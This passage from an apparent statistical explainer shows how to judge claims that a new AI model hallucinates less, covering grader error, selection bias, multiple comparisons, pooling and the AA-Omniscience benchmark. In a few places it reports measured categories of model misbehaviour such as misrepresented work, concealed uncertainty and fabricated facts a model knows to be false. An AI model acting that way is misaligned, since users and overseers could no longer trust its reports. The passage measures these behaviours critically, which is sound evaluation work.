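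A reader can check for the bias by comparing the flagged conversations with prompts selected without regard to past failures. In OpenAI's August results, Luna's reduction was about the same on flagged conversations as on fact-heavy prompts, and so was Sol's. If selection had caused much of the gain, the reduction should have been larger on the flagged conversations, so these results show little sign of the bias. But for the July comparison of Sol with GPT-5.5, where the bias would matter most, OpenAI reported factual error rates only on flagged conversations.

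Developers can also build the test set from both models' failures. Before the release, they could run both models on a large sample of ordinary prompts, collect an equal number of failures from each, and then run both again on the combined set. In the example with unrelated weak points, each model would hallucinate on 50% of the prompts collected from its own failures and 18% of those collected from the other's, or 34% overall, so the false difference would disappear.

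### Errors by the model grader

A model grader can miss a false answer or mark a true one as false. Let h be the true share of false answers. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of false answers that it marks as false, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of true answers that it marks as false. The observed hallucination rate is

s × h + f × (1 − h) = f + (s − f) × h.

If a grader makes errors at the same rates on both models, the measured difference between them is smaller than the true one. It equals the true difference multiplied by s − f, where s is the share of hallucinations the grader flags and f is the share of other answers it wrongly flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 0.9 and f is 0.1. True hallucination rates of 20% and 15% would be measured as 26% and 22%, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4, and the relative reduction from 25% to about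 15%. The worse model therefore looks closer to the better one, and a test is more likely to find no difference.

A grader that errs more often on one model than on the other can create a difference in scores. Suppose both models have a true hallucination rate of 20%, but f is 10% for the predecessor and 6% for the successor, perhaps because the successor phrases its true answers more clearly. The observed rates are then 26.0% and 22.8%. This false difference of 3.2 points would be statistically significant with 4,000 separate questions per model, but not with 1,000.

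In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write the same formula in terms of correct answers. They warn that some reported improvements may come from the grader's errors rather than from better models.

Recent graders seem to be too strict more often than too lenient. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's marks with human labels for 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and finds that they agree on 95.3%. The grader missed 0.46% of the false answers but marked 8.5% of the true ones as false, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. With those error rates, if a model's true hallucination rate fell from 10% to 5%, its measured rate would fall from 17.6% to 13.1%, so halving would look like a cut of about a quarter.

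In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, the grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The grader marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, while the humans marked 28.0% incorrect. It marked incorrect about 97% of the answers that humans considered incorrect, but also 15% of those they considered correct, some of which were only underspecified. A successor that writes shorter or more cautious answers could score worse with such a grader even if it states fewer falsehoods.

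The measured accuracy of a grader also depends on who labels the claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) checked several graders against two annotators. GPT-5.2 missed one of the 46 claims that one annotator considered unsupported, with few false alarms, but it flagged 12 claims that the other annotator considered supported. The annotators mostly labelled different claims, so the difference could come from the claims as well as the annotators. They agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims that both labelled.

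Many studies report only agreement, which isn't enough to use the formula. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in 82.6% to 93% of cases on question-answering tests. A reader can't tell from this how many mismatches were missed errors and how many were false alarms, or whether the split would be the same for another model's answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly unequal grader error can distort a comparison. He had two graders mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known correct answers. These are the results with one grader, Mistral Large. Positive numbers mean that Gemma was more accurate.

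| Subject | True difference, in points | Difference according to the grader | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −7.8 to −1.6 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |

In mathematics, the grader turned a near-tie into a significant difference, and in biology it reversed the ranking. The other grader made both errors too. Errors in a system card are probably less severe, because a model and its successor may write in similar styles, whereas Gemma and Qwen come from different companies, and because OpenAI's graders can search the web. But the mathematics error came from graders that were only moderately worse at judging one model than the other, and that gap could have been due to chance.

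With enough human-checked answers, a developer can estimate s and f and solve the formula for the true rate:

h = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

In the first invented example, this correction turns 26% back into 20%. Lee and colleagues recommend it, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f. The correction can make the estimate worse if the developer measures the grader's errors on one model and applies them to both. When Fiedler did this for biology, the estimate went from −12.7 points to −33.0, further from the true +4.8.

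Measuring the grader's errors separately for each model avoids this problem but takes many human-checked answers. Lee and colleagues estimate that, with a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, you need about 200 checked answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide for one model's accuracy. An interval 2 points wide would take about 5,000. The best method in Fiedler's study starts from the human-checked answers and uses the grader only to make the estimate more precise. For mathematics, its estimate was −0.9 points, which is close to the truth, but the interval ran from −8.4 to 5.9.

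A developer should at least have experts mark a random sample of each model's answers, without telling them which model wrote each answer, and publish s and f for both models. The sample should include questions on which the grader gave both models the same mark, as well as the discordant questions that determine the measured difference, because a grader that wrongly rejects one model's answer can make a discordant question look like one that both models got wrong.

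### Hedged answers and long answers

If a successor abstains more than its predecessor, its measured rate depends more on how well the grader recognizes abstention, and graders have trouble with this. Haas and colleagues had a grader mark each answer ten times. The answers with the most inconsistent marks included replies that claimed the information was hard to find, and soft refusals, such as one that called a character's tenure very long without giving the number of years. If 5% of a successor's replies were like this (an invented figure) and the grader marked half of them as incorrect, the successor's measured false-answer rate would be 2.5 points higher than if the grader had counted them all as abstentions.

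Publishing the rate both ways would show how much these replies affect it. OpenAI does something similar on a biology test for GPT-5.5 Instant, reporting one score that counts refusals as failures and another that counts them as successes. The model scores just above the expert baseline when refusals count as successes, and below it otherwise.

Adjusting for answer length can reverse a comparison. On HealthBench, where longer answers tend to score higher, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower raw score than GPT-5.5 (55.6 versus 58.4), but its answers averaged 1,764 characters, compared with 2,313 for GPT-5.5. After the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, at 57.0 versus 56.5.

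Length has the opposite effect on a response-level hallucination rate. OpenAI estimated the HealthBench adjustment by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, and it could adjust hallucination rates the same way. The raw rate is closer to users' experience because they receive answers at the length the model writes. The adjusted rate is better evidence of whether the model's claims became more reliable.

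### Reasoning effort, web access and system prompts

Developers can run a model at several levels of reasoning effort and choose which results to publish. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, reports "the maximum at any effort". This favours a model that was run at more effort levels. If a model's true score is the same at five levels and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. The bias cancels if the developer treats both models alike, but not if the successor ran at five levels and the predecessor at one. Comparing the models at each effort level avoids the problem.

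When a model has web access, its test score depends on how well it searches as well as on what it learned in training. If only the successor can search, the search tool may explain its lower hallucination rate. Even if both models can search, scores from different months could differ because web pages change, as do facts such as who holds an office. Running both models on the same day, once with search and once without, would separate these effects.

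The software used to run a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, with the test's standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure hallucination, and few settings are likely to have such a large effect on factual questions. But a 37-point gap for a single model is a good reason to check whether both models in a comparison used the same software.

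System prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can also make a comparison unfair. OpenAI used to test and deploy its models with extra prompts that told them to be careful not to overwrite users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. Testing both generations without the extra prompts would make the older models look more careless than they were in use. The same could happen in a hallucination test if the predecessor relied on an instruction to admit uncertainty and the successor had learned to do so in training. The solution is to run each model with the prompt it has in actual use, and then both with the same prompt. OpenAI ran its tests for the Astra launch in its research environment or through its developer interface, and notes that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

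### Models and tests that change between releases

Developers update models after release, so one name can refer to several versions. OpenAI compares a successor with recent versions of older models, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to switch today. But if an update made the predecessor worse, as one did for GPT-6 Luna, the successor can appear to be an improvement when it only matches the predecessor's original performance. If an update made the predecessor better, the comparison understates how much the successor improved on the launch version.

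It can be hard to tell which version of a model a developer tested, as in the card for the August update of GPT-5.6. For disallowed content, OpenAI compared the new models with the "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant. For HealthBench, the scores and average answer lengths for GPT-5.5 Instant are identical to those in the May card, so OpenAI probably reused the May results. For hallucination, OpenAI names only "GPT-5.5 Instant", which could mean either the version in the May card or the June Update.

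Scores can also change because the tests do, which is why OpenAI warns against comparing disallowed-content scores across system cards. After updating its version of HealthBench, OpenAI recomputed older models' scores for the GPT-5.5 Instant card. By the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its simulation of ChatGPT conversations too much to fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

A difference between a successor's rate in a new card and its predecessor's rate in an old one could therefore reflect a change in the grader. The direction of this bias is unpredictable. Developers can detect such a change by running one unchanged old model on every new version of the test. If its hallucination rate changes by more than chance would explain, the test has changed. Publishing the exact version of each model and the date of each run would also help.

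### A misconfigured test

A score can change because the developer ran the test incorrectly. When Astra launched on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported that it scored 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results "to correct for a misconfiguration", and the card now gives its score as 64.7. The correction increased Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2.

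HealthBench Professional isn't a hallucination test, but a configuration error can affect any test. A confidence interval around the score of 63.4 would have described the precision of a wrongly configured test. OpenAI doesn't say what the misconfiguration was, so readers can't tell whether it could have affected other tests.

This error made the new model look worse. There is some reason to expect that the errors developers fail to catch will more often make a new model look better, because developers look for a mistake when the score is disappointing but may not when it is pleasing. An easy check is to rerun a familiar older model under the new configuration, since its score should be close to the known value. Publishing the answers would let outsiders find mistakes as well.

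### Leaked questions

If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model may be able to recite the answers. This usually favours the successor, because developers train it later, when a public test has had more time to spread across the web. Suppose, for illustration, that a successor has memorized the answers to 3% of a test's questions and would otherwise have hallucinated on half of those. Its measured hallucination rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, but users who ask about other things don't benefit.

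A training set can give a similar advantage without containing the test. Haas and colleagues found that 119 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model whose training data happened to include a good list of these dates could gain up to 2.7 points in accuracy from real knowledge of a very narrow subject.

The best check is to write new questions after both models have finished training. For example, OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data included the older software vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test of whether models can exploit known flaws, so it built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.

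| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

Both scores are much lower on the new version. Some of the drop may be due to earlier exposure, but the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. Astra still scored higher, which is the important result for comparing the two models. A developer could write a similar new test for hallucination by asking about facts from older documents that no existing test uses. Questions about recent events would be less suitable because they would also test how recent each model's training data is.

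Private test sets are less likely to leak, but the developer has access to them. OpenAI trains on information from users, and it does not state in the hallucination sections of its system cards whether it excluded the flagged conversations from training. If it trained on them, the successor may have learned to avoid those specific errors. OpenAI took a precaution against this in Astra's jailbreak test, where half of the prompts came from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

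### Noise ceilings

No test has perfect answer keys and a perfect grader, so even a model that never hallucinated would lose some points. The expected score of such a model is the test's noise ceiling, or its noise floor if the score is a hallucination rate. In the grader formula, a model with no false answers still has an observed rate of f, which is 8.5% when GPT-5 mini grades TruthfulQA. With that grader, a fall in the true rate from 2% to 1% would appear as a fall from 10.3% to 9.4%. As both models approach the floor, their measured rates converge, and a real improvement can look like no difference.

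OpenAI believes that HealthBench, which is more than a year old, is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the most capable models. The scores on one variant, HealthBench Consensus, fit this description, with GPT-5 at 95.6 and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra at 95.5. On HealthBench Professional, the same models scored 46.2, 60.5 and 64.7. A reader who saw only the Consensus scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had not improved at answering health questions.

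While cleaning SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. They then replaced exact numeric answers with acceptable ranges. This raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In a system card, the 1.9-point gain would look like modest progress, even though the model had not changed.

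Incorrect answer keys can also favour the predecessor. If a key contains a common mistake, a model that repeats the mistake gets credit, and a successor that has learned the correct answer loses a point.

Human labels limit tests of longer texts in the same way. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used two test sets in which people had marked hallucinations in summaries. Two adjudicators reviewed the cases where a model's judgment conflicted with the original label. Their corrections raised the measured accuracy of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at detecting hallucinations by 2.3 to 8.5 points. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the adjudicators reviewed only the disagreements and would have missed labels that were wrong in the models' favour. The adjudicators also agreed with each other only 83% to 87% of the time, so some summaries may have no label that everyone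 would accept.

A developer can check how close a test is to its ceiling by having experts review the questions that both models apparently got wrong, starting with those where they gave the same answer. Some of these shared answers will be misconceptions, but others will be correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. If most of the remaining "hallucinations" turn out to be correct answers, the test can no longer show which model hallucinates less.

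## How should results on several benchmarks be read together?

When two models are compared on many benchmarks, a few results will favour the new model by chance, so it is a mistake to pick out one favourable result and ignore the rest. It is also a mistake to dismiss several small reductions in hallucination because none is statistically significant alone, since together they may be strong evidence.

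### Significant results that arise by chance

When two models have the same true hallucination rate, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. If a developer runs 20 independent tests with no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. At the 10% level, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

Half of these false alarms favour the successor, so a developer looking only for improvements would have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant improvement among 20 tests at the 5% level (1 − 0.975^20).

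Three prompt sets with two measures each give six comparisons, and running them at five levels of reasoning effort gives 30. Tests that use the same answers aren't independent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is usually lower than the formula for independent tests gives, but the average number of false alarms stays the same.

Repeating one test with a revised analysis also raises the odds of getting a significant result by chance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its method forecasts a model's misbehaviour better than a rival method. The p-value was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 after the researchers improved their method, and 0.047 after they corrected an error in the rival's figures. They published all three, although reporting only the 0.006 would have made their evidence look stronger.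 They warn that the 0.047 is not confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

### The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests at the 5% level, a p-value must be 0.01 or lower to count as significant. The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections are less strict. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, as in this invented list from five benchmarks.

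| p-value | Holm threshold | Significant (Holm) | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Significant (Benjamini-Hochberg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | Yes | 1 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes | 2 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | No | 3 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.0250 | No | 4 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.04 | No |
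| 0.600 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.0500 | No | 5 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.05 | No |

Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones are not significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Without correction, four of the five results would be significant. Three remain with Benjamini-Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni.

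Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, however the tests are related, so it suits a developer who wants to announce an improvement on a particular benchmark. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at 5% or less, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. It is better suited to screening a long list of benchmarks for changes to investigate.

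Chandrahas points out that either correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, including those it didn't publish. His MMLU reanalysis also shows that corrected p-values are a poor basis for fine distinctions between results. The three gaps that lost significance differed in size but had the same corrected p-value, 0.065, because Holm's method works from the smallest raw p-value to the largest and raises any corrected value that would be lower than the one before it.

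Corrections make true differences harder to detect. With 20 tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.0025, which requires a difference of 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable difference at that threshold rises from 2.80 standard errors to 3.86, so detecting a difference of the same number of points would take about 1.9 times as many questions. If a developer names one main comparison before the test, that comparison needs no correction. A reader who decided before seeing the results to consider only legal questions can likewise use the legal benchmark's result without correction.

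### The uncorrected tests in the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 for the Fisher tests in the GPT-5.6 card and states that it did not correct for multiple comparisons. Besides the 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and the 30% fall in misrepresented work, it found a significant 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a significant fall of roughly 40% in disallowed responses about mental health.

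OpenAI's disclosure helps readers adjust their confidence in the list, but they also need the number of categories, which the text doesn't give. Williams and colleagues, who developed the simulation, tracked 20. If OpenAI tested 20 categories for Sol and none had truly changed, about two would be significant by chance, and four or more would be significant about 13% of the time if the tests were independent. Four significant results are therefore weak evidence that anything changed.

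The sizes of the changes are more informative than their number. In real conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found concealed uncertainty in 247 of every 100,000 responses and misrepresented work in 259. If the two were also about equally common in the GPT-5.5 simulation, the 30% fall was about three times as many standard errors from zero as the 10% fall. The 10% fall must have been at least about 1.6 standard errors from zero to pass the threshold, so the 30% fall was about 5 or more from zero and would remain significant after any of the corrections above.

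The fall in concealed uncertainty is less secure. This category is closely related to hallucination because it covers responses that present uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. With 20 categories and an overall significance level of 10%, the strictest Holm threshold would be 0.005. OpenAI doesn't give the p-value in the text, so it could be well below that threshold or just under 0.1.

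A lenient, uncorrected threshold makes sense for detecting increases in harmful behaviour, because missing a real increase usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm. That threshold is too lenient for claims of improvement, so a developer could use it for increases and apply Holm's correction before claiming any reductions.

### Why significant results tend to be too large

Even when a significant reduction is real, its measured size is often too large. In the earlier invented example, the standard error was 1.05 points, so a measured reduction had to be at least 2.1 points to be significant. A true reduction of 1 point reached that threshold only about 16% of the time, and when it did, the measured reduction was more than twice the true one.

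For a true reduction d, the significant reductions average

d + SE × φ(k) / (1 − Φ(k)), where k = 1.96 − d / SE.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at k, and 1 − Φ is the area under the curve above k. In the example, k is about 1.01 and the average is 1 + 1.05 × 0.240 / 0.157, or about 2.6 points. If developers publicized only significant reductions, readers would see an average improvement about 2.6 times the true one.

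Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this factor the exaggeration ratio in *Beyond Power Calculations*. It is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it rises to about 1.4 at 50% power and becomes a problem below that. At very low power, a significant result can also point in the wrong direction. In the example, this would happen to about one significant result in 90.

Gelman and Carlin discuss a study of 2,972 people which reported that 56% of very attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). But known influences mostly shift the sex ratio by well under 3 points, and they expected any true effect of attractiveness to be well under 1 point. Even if the true effect were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being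 in the wrong direction.

The calculation requires an estimate of the true difference from outside the test, because the measured difference may be exaggerated. For a new model, a reader might use the reductions that earlier releases achieved on large tests, though this gives only a rough estimate. Lakens (2025), who is critical of the method, notes that Gelman himself has said the calculations have "rhetorical value" and that he wouldn't use them in practice. The calculations are better for judging how sceptical to be of a barely significant result than for correcting it to a precise number.

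### The headline figure for GPT-5.5 Instant

Choosing the largest of several results can exaggerate an improvement even if all of them are statistically significant. OpenAI had at least six factuality results to choose from when it announced GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, because it had measured both claim-level and response-level rates on each of three prompt sets.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports two results. The new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) repeats both figures in the same order.

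The announcement gives no figure for the fact-heavy prompts, although OpenAI calls them its "primary prompt set" in the system card. It also gives no response-level rates, which probably fell by less than the claim-level rates. In the earlier invented example, where 5% of claims are false and each response contains 10 claims, a 52.5% cut in the claim-level rate lowers the response-level rate by 47%. If the new model also made 11 claims per response, the reduction would be 42%. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were about 11% longer than its predecessor's on HealthBench, so it plausibly makes more claims per response.

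Leading with the high-stakes prompts is reasonable because errors about medicine, law and money can do the most harm. The smaller figure, 37.3% on the flagged conversations, is also a substantial improvement, and it is more relevant to people whose questions resemble those conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains on all three prompt sets.

How much the choice inflated the larger figure depends on whether OpenAI made it before or after seeing the results. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to lead with the high-stakes prompts, the choice would add no bias. If it picked the largest of the three reductions afterward, that figure would be about 2.5 points too high on average, assuming the true reduction was the same on all three prompt sets and each measured reduction had an independent standard error of 3 points (an invented figure). Publishing all six reductions with their confidence intervals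 would make the timing matter much less.

### Pooling several small reductions

Suppose that four independent benchmarks each show a 1.5-point reduction with a standard error of 1.05 points (again invented). Each result is 1.43 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.15. A reader who takes them one at a time finds no detectable difference on any of the four, and might conclude that the models are almost certainly equal.

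The average reduction is also 1.5 points, but averaging four independent results halves the standard error, to 1.05 / √4 = 0.525 points. The average is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.004 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.5 points. Together, the four individually inconclusive results are good evidence of a small improvement.

Holm's correction would have the opposite effect on these results, raising the smallest p-value from 0.15 to about 0.6. It is used to identify which individual benchmarks show a difference, and here we can't identify any. Pooling instead tests whether the successor is better on average across all four.

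If the benchmarks differ in precision, the more precise ones should count for more. The usual method weights each reduction dᵢ by 1 / SEᵢ²:

pooled reduction = Σ(dᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²), with standard error 1 / √Σ(1 / SEᵢ²).

A benchmark with a standard error of 0.5 points gets four times the weight of one with a standard error of 1 point.

Pooling is valid only if the benchmarks use independent questions. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, for example, share questions, so they partly repeat the same evidence. If the errors in the four results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their average would be 0.83 points instead of 0.525, and the average would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero. Pooling also doesn't remove a shared bias, such as a grader that favours the successor on all four.

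The October update of GPT-6 Luna had higher error rates on all six of OpenAI's measures. If the six results were independent and the model hadn't changed, they would all change in the same direction only 3% of the time. But they are probably two measures of the same answers on each of three prompt sets, which makes them closer to three independent results. Three independent results would all change in the same direction 25% of the time. The sizes of the increases would be better evidence than their shared direction.

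The benchmarks must also measure the same quantity. An average of a claim-level rate and a response-level rate has no clear meaning. The "fabricated facts" category in OpenAI's simulations is even further from an ordinary error rate. According to Williams and colleagues, it covers information that a model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, so it excludes honest mistakes. A rise in that category doesn't contradict a fall in factual errors, and averaging the two would hide both changes.

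The average must include every benchmark the developer ran. Suppose two models have the same true rates and a developer runs 12 independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of 1.05 points, but publishes only the four best results. Those four would show an average reduction of about 1.1 points, which is about 2.0 standard errors from zero by the pooling formula. A reader who pooled them would wrongly find a significant improvement about half the time.

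### When benchmarks disagree

Suppose a successor's hallucination rate falls by 2.5 points on benchmark A and by 1.0 point on benchmark B, each with a standard error of 1.05. The reduction on A is significant and the one on B is not. These results would not establish that the new model improved on the kind of question in A but not on the kind in B.

To test that conclusion, we have to compare the two reductions directly. They differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of √(1.05² + 1.05²), or 1.48, so the difference is about one standard error from zero. The results are compatible with the same true improvement on both benchmarks. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant.

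Even very different p-values may not indicate a real disagreement. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of 0.2, which most people would ignore, with one of 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. They correspond to results 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the results differ by only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

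The mistake is common among scientists. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. In 111 of them, the researchers tested females and males separately and treated the differing p-values as evidence of a sex difference.

OpenAI also compared two improvements when it said that GPT-5.5 Instant made its largest gains "in domains where accuracy matters most". The reductions were 52.5% on the high-stakes prompts and 37.3% on the other set, a gap of 15.2 points. If each reduction had an independent standard error of 6 points (an invented figure), the gap would have a standard error of 8.5 points and would not be statistically significant. The smaller reduction would still be more than six standard errors from zero, so we could be confident that the model improved on both sets of prompts, but not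 that it improved more on the high-stakes ones.

For more than two benchmarks, an analyst can check whether the results vary more than chance would explain by calculating

Q = Σ (dᵢ − pooled reduction)² / SEᵢ².

If the true reduction is the same everywhere, Q should be close to the number of benchmarks minus one. Suppose four independent benchmarks show reductions of 4, 3, 0 and −1 points, where the negative number is an increase in hallucination, each with a standard error of 1.05. The average is again 1.5 points, 2.9 standard errors from zero. But Q is 15.4 instead of about 3, and chance alone would produce a value that large only about 0.15% of the time. The successor is better on average over these four benchmarks, but the true reduction differs between them.

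The developer should then report the benchmarks separately and look for what distinguishes the ones that improved. Those benchmarks may have short questions, allow web access, or use a different grader. With four benchmarks, someone will almost always find a plausible explanation after the fact, so the developer should test that explanation on new questions before relying on it.

Users who know which benchmark resembles their own work can give it the most weight. For those who want to know how the successor would do on another benchmark of the same general kind, the variation between benchmarks adds uncertainty. The four changes have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 1.2. With only four benchmarks, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average, from −2.3 to 5.3 points. The average improvement on these four benchmarks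 is clear, but the data are not enough to determine whether the successor hallucinates less on others like them.

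## Can outside tests and real use settle what the release benchmarks leave open?

Outside tests and data from real use can answer some of what release benchmarks leave open, but the results published so far rarely show whether users will see fewer false statements from a particular new model than from its predecessor. Independent benchmarks come closest to an impartial comparison, but their hallucination rates are easy to misread.

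### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of knowledge and hallucination by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates other companies' models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and an automated process removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each remaining question has a short, exact answer, such as the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place.

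Models answer from memory, without web access. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so wrong guesses are harder to blame on the instructions than on a test that doesn't mention guessing. A Google model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partially correct answers are accurate but not at the right level of detail, such as 25 when the reference answer is 24.8.

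Let C, P, I and A be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and N their total. Artificial Analysis publishes three measures:

- accuracy = C / N
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (C − I) / N
- hallucination rate = I / (P + I + A)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and withheld answers. Because it excludes correct answers, it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong.

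The April 2026 results for GPT-5.5 show how much this matters. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed it at 57% accuracy, the highest of any model, and an index of 20. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported a hallucination rate of about 86% for GPT-5.5, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The 86% is for a slightly lower reasoning setting than the 57%, but the index implies the same rate at the higher setting. The shares of all questions below are calculated from the published figures and rounded.

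| April 2026 | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions, not 86%. That is still almost twice as many as Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 almost never declined to answer.

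The rate can even rise while wrong answers fall. If a hypothetical predecessor answers 40% of the questions correctly and 45% wrongly, its hallucination rate is 45 / 60, or 75%. If its successor answers 57% correctly and 37% wrongly, the rate is 37 / 43, or 86%. The successor's rate is 11 points higher, despite fewer wrong answers, because partial answers and abstentions have fallen from 15% to 6%. Someone choosing between the two would probably prefer the successor, unless they had a way to look up whatever the model declined to answer.

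A very low hallucination rate can be equally misleading. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It probably achieved this rate by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer, and the rate doesn't measure how many it could answer.

Jackson and colleagues ran each model through the full test only once. They justify this with repeated runs of a few models, in which the index had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, because changing a single answer moves the published index by at least 0.017 points. The standard deviation between runs was therefore under half a point on the published index. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty, with a standard error of about 1.2 points for a model with GPT-5.5's results.

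In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result. This kind of change affects the hallucination rate less than the other measures. If you removed 20 of every 100 questions, all of which GPT-5.5 had answered correctly, its accuracy would drop from 57% to 46% and its index from 20 to 0, but its hallucination rate would still be 86%.

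Leaked questions don't seem to be a serious problem. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the questions and keeps the rest private. When it compared 86 models on the two sets in October, they scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had trained on the public questions, those scores should have been higher.

### Comparing the results with OpenAI's

The outside test of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, supports OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. These figures imply that the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by at least 47%, whatever Sol's accuracy was, which is too large a change for sampling error to explain.

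Most of the gain came from Astra answering less. If Sol's accuracy was 59%, for example, Sol gave wrong answers to about 38% of the questions and Astra to about 19%. Of that 19-point drop, 4 points became correct answers and 15 became partial answers or abstentions. OpenAI also found "substantially fewer factual errors" using very different prompts, and the agreement between the two results is good evidence that Astra improved.

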